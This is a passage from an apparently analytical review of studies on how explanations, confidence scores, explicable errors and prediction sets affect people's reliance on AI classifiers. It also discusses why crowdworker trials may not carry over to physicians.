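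The exercise trial gave people explanations but no confidence scores, and the other trial had no group that saw explanations, so the two trials cannot show whether explanations or confidence scores are better. The averages in the exercise trial imply that people followed roughly 73 per cent of the correct suggestions and 58 per cent of the wrong ones, so they distinguished only weakly between them. When the suggestion was wrong, people with AI support chose correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. All the supported groups received some explanation, so the trial doesn't show whether a suggestion without an explanation would have misled them less.

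*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) cites a recent meta-analysis by Haag of explainable AI in decision support, which found that the type of explanation made no significant difference to task performance. The paper also describes many studies in which people made better decisions with explanations, and others in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers if they have to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Their own trial did not reproduce this benefit, and they suspect that an explanation aimed at the participant's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel it.

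Users also overestimate how much such help is worth. Participants in the labelling trial said they would pay $1.70 to $1.84 to keep their form of help for another 16 photographs, though it had raised their expected earnings by less than a dollar.

### Errors that people expect

Olmo and colleagues, who call an error explicable if people would expect it, tried to make networks' errors more explicable. Ordinary training penalises mistaking a dog for a cat as heavily as mistaking it for an aeroplane, so they changed the penalty. For a picture of class $c$, it becomes

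$$L = -\sum_j W_{cj} \ln p_j$$

where $W_{cj}$ is large if people consider class $j$ a reasonable answer for a picture of class $c$. They obtained the weights in three ways: from 50 crowdworkers who rated possible confusions between ten classes, from 511,400 existing labels that people had given to individual pictures, and from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning.

On ImageNet photographs, a network fine-tuned with the WordNet weights was 78.7 per cent accurate, compared with 79.7 per cent for the original. Crowdworkers rated how reasonable the errors were, on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 4. The average was 2.90 for the fine-tuned network and 1.46 for the original. Accuracy sometimes fell much further. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 91.9 to 91.2 per cent with the crowdworkers' ratings, but to 83.6 per cent with the labels for individual pictures.

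The ratings probably overstate the typical improvement, because the researchers selected errors that were far from the true class. On the CIFAR-100 pictures that both the original and the fine-tuned network got wrong, the two networks gave the same wrong answer 69 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned network's answer was closer in meaning to the true class than the original's for 18 per cent of the pictures, and further from it for 13 per cent.

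The new penalty also changes what the probabilities mean. If the weights for a class add up to 1, the penalty is lowest when each predicted probability equals the corresponding weight ($p_j = W_{cj}$). Suppose the weights for shirts are 0.7 for shirt, 0.2 for t-shirt and 0.1 for coat. The penalty for a shirt is then lowest at probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, however clear the picture. A system that declines to answer below 80 per cent would decline every shirt. Developers who wanted both reasonable errors and a useful measure of sureness would have to recalibrate the probabilities afterwards.

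Olmo and colleagues argue that surprising errors destroy trust, but their raters judged only whether errors were reasonable, so the study did not measure trust or decisions. Surprising errors also have the advantage of being easy to catch. Because random errors would have been too obvious, Buçinca and colleagues designed their trial so that the system's wrong suggestions matched the choices people were likely to make. Participants followed 58 per cent of the wrong suggestions, although some would have made the same choice without help. In medicine, physicians are least likely to correct errors that they might also make.

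A more surprising error is also not necessarily more harmful. Olmo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a kangaroo for a boy. People would find this strange, but the car would still stop, whereas it might not stop if it mistook the kangaroo for a bottle.

### Noise that users do not notice

People may also want to predict what a classifier will do with a new input. Schuff and colleagues developed a six-question scale to measure how predictable a system seems and compared the ratings with how well people predicted its answers. Their 200 participants studied a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program often fails on negation. For example, it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. Each participant saw 20 reviews with the program's answers, half of them wrong, and then predicted its answers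 to new sentences.

The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups used the normal program. Two of these saw a heatmap over the words, two saw a bar chart of the same information, and two saw no explanation. In each pair, one group could also try their own sentences. The remaining two of the eight groups saw versions of the program that added random noise to the word scores, with no explanations.

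| Change | Effect on how predictable the program seemed | Effect on correct predictions of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Form of explanation | Significant (p = 0.03) | None detected (p = 0.24) |
| Amount of noise | None detected (p = 0.67) | Significant (p < 0.01) |

People found the program more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, although both showed the same information and neither detectably improved people's predictions. It is unclear whether heatmaps made the program seem more predictable or bar charts made it seem less so. Across all participants, perceived and actual predictability were almost uncorrelated ($r$ = 0.05). However, a more flexible analysis found that people who thought the program more predictable made somewhat better predictions, while people who trusted it more made worse ones.

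As expected, noise made the answers harder to predict, but people did not notice, even though the examples included repeated sentences that could reveal inconsistent answers. With only 25 people in each noisy group, the study could have missed a small effect. In another study, also with 200 people, Schuff and colleagues used a fictional classifier of coloured shapes, and participants' ratings did reflect how predictable it was. The researchers suggest that people judging restaurant reviews relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive, which they could not do with arbitrary shapes.

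Randomness in training would be even harder to notice, because a trained image classifier, unlike the noisy program, gives the same answer every time for the same image. Users have to be told about it. Participants in the trials described here were not told how often retraining would change an answer, so the trials provide no direct evidence on whether randomness explicability helps users.

A fairly simple trial could compare three groups of users. The first would see "shirt, 95 per cent" from a single network. The second would see the same answer and also learn that 13 of 32 retrained networks had answered "t-shirt". The third would see only the average probability from all 32. If the second group overruled more wrong answers than the first but no more than the third, the benefit would come from a better probability, and users would not need to know about retraining.

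### From crowdworkers to physicians

Random assignment makes these trials good evidence that a display changed what people did. They can refute a general claim, for example that people will overrule a wrong answer if they can see the model's confidence. They are much weaker evidence about the size of any benefit to experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants "experts", but they recruited them on Prolific to label everyday photographs. Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts often rely on AI much as other people do, but they do not know whether experts would also learn from contrastive explanations in their own field.

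The results of experiments with strict lists could reverse if the participants were experts. If a list contains the right label 95 per cent of the time, people who must choose from it can be right at most 95 per cent of the time. This limit hardly matters to people who are right 76 per cent of the time on their own, but it would make a physician who is right 97 per cent of the time less accurate. Physicians also have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history, and sometimes have good reason to choose a diagnosis outside the list.

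*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with several experts' labels for the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class, but often included unlikely ones that a clinician would have to spend time ruling out. The study did not test whether the sets improved diagnoses.

The conditions of a trial also differ from those of a clinic. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every response, while a physician may wait months to learn it or never find out. Half the example answers in the restaurant study were wrong, which gave people good reason to stay alert. If a classifier is wrong once in a hundred cases, users may stop checking, as the operator in Tempe did. Skills can also decline over much longer periods than these experiments covered. Buçinca and colleagues describe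 accountants whose loss of skill became apparent only when their company stopped using a system they had used for years.

To test pairwise explicability directly, researchers would have to study cases where physicians disagree with the classifier. Suppose physicians are right in 70 per cent of these cases, and a specialist network's estimate would raise this to 75 per cent. A trial would need about 1,250 disagreements in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain. If physicians disagree with the classifier on one scan in 20, the trial would need about 50,000 scans.
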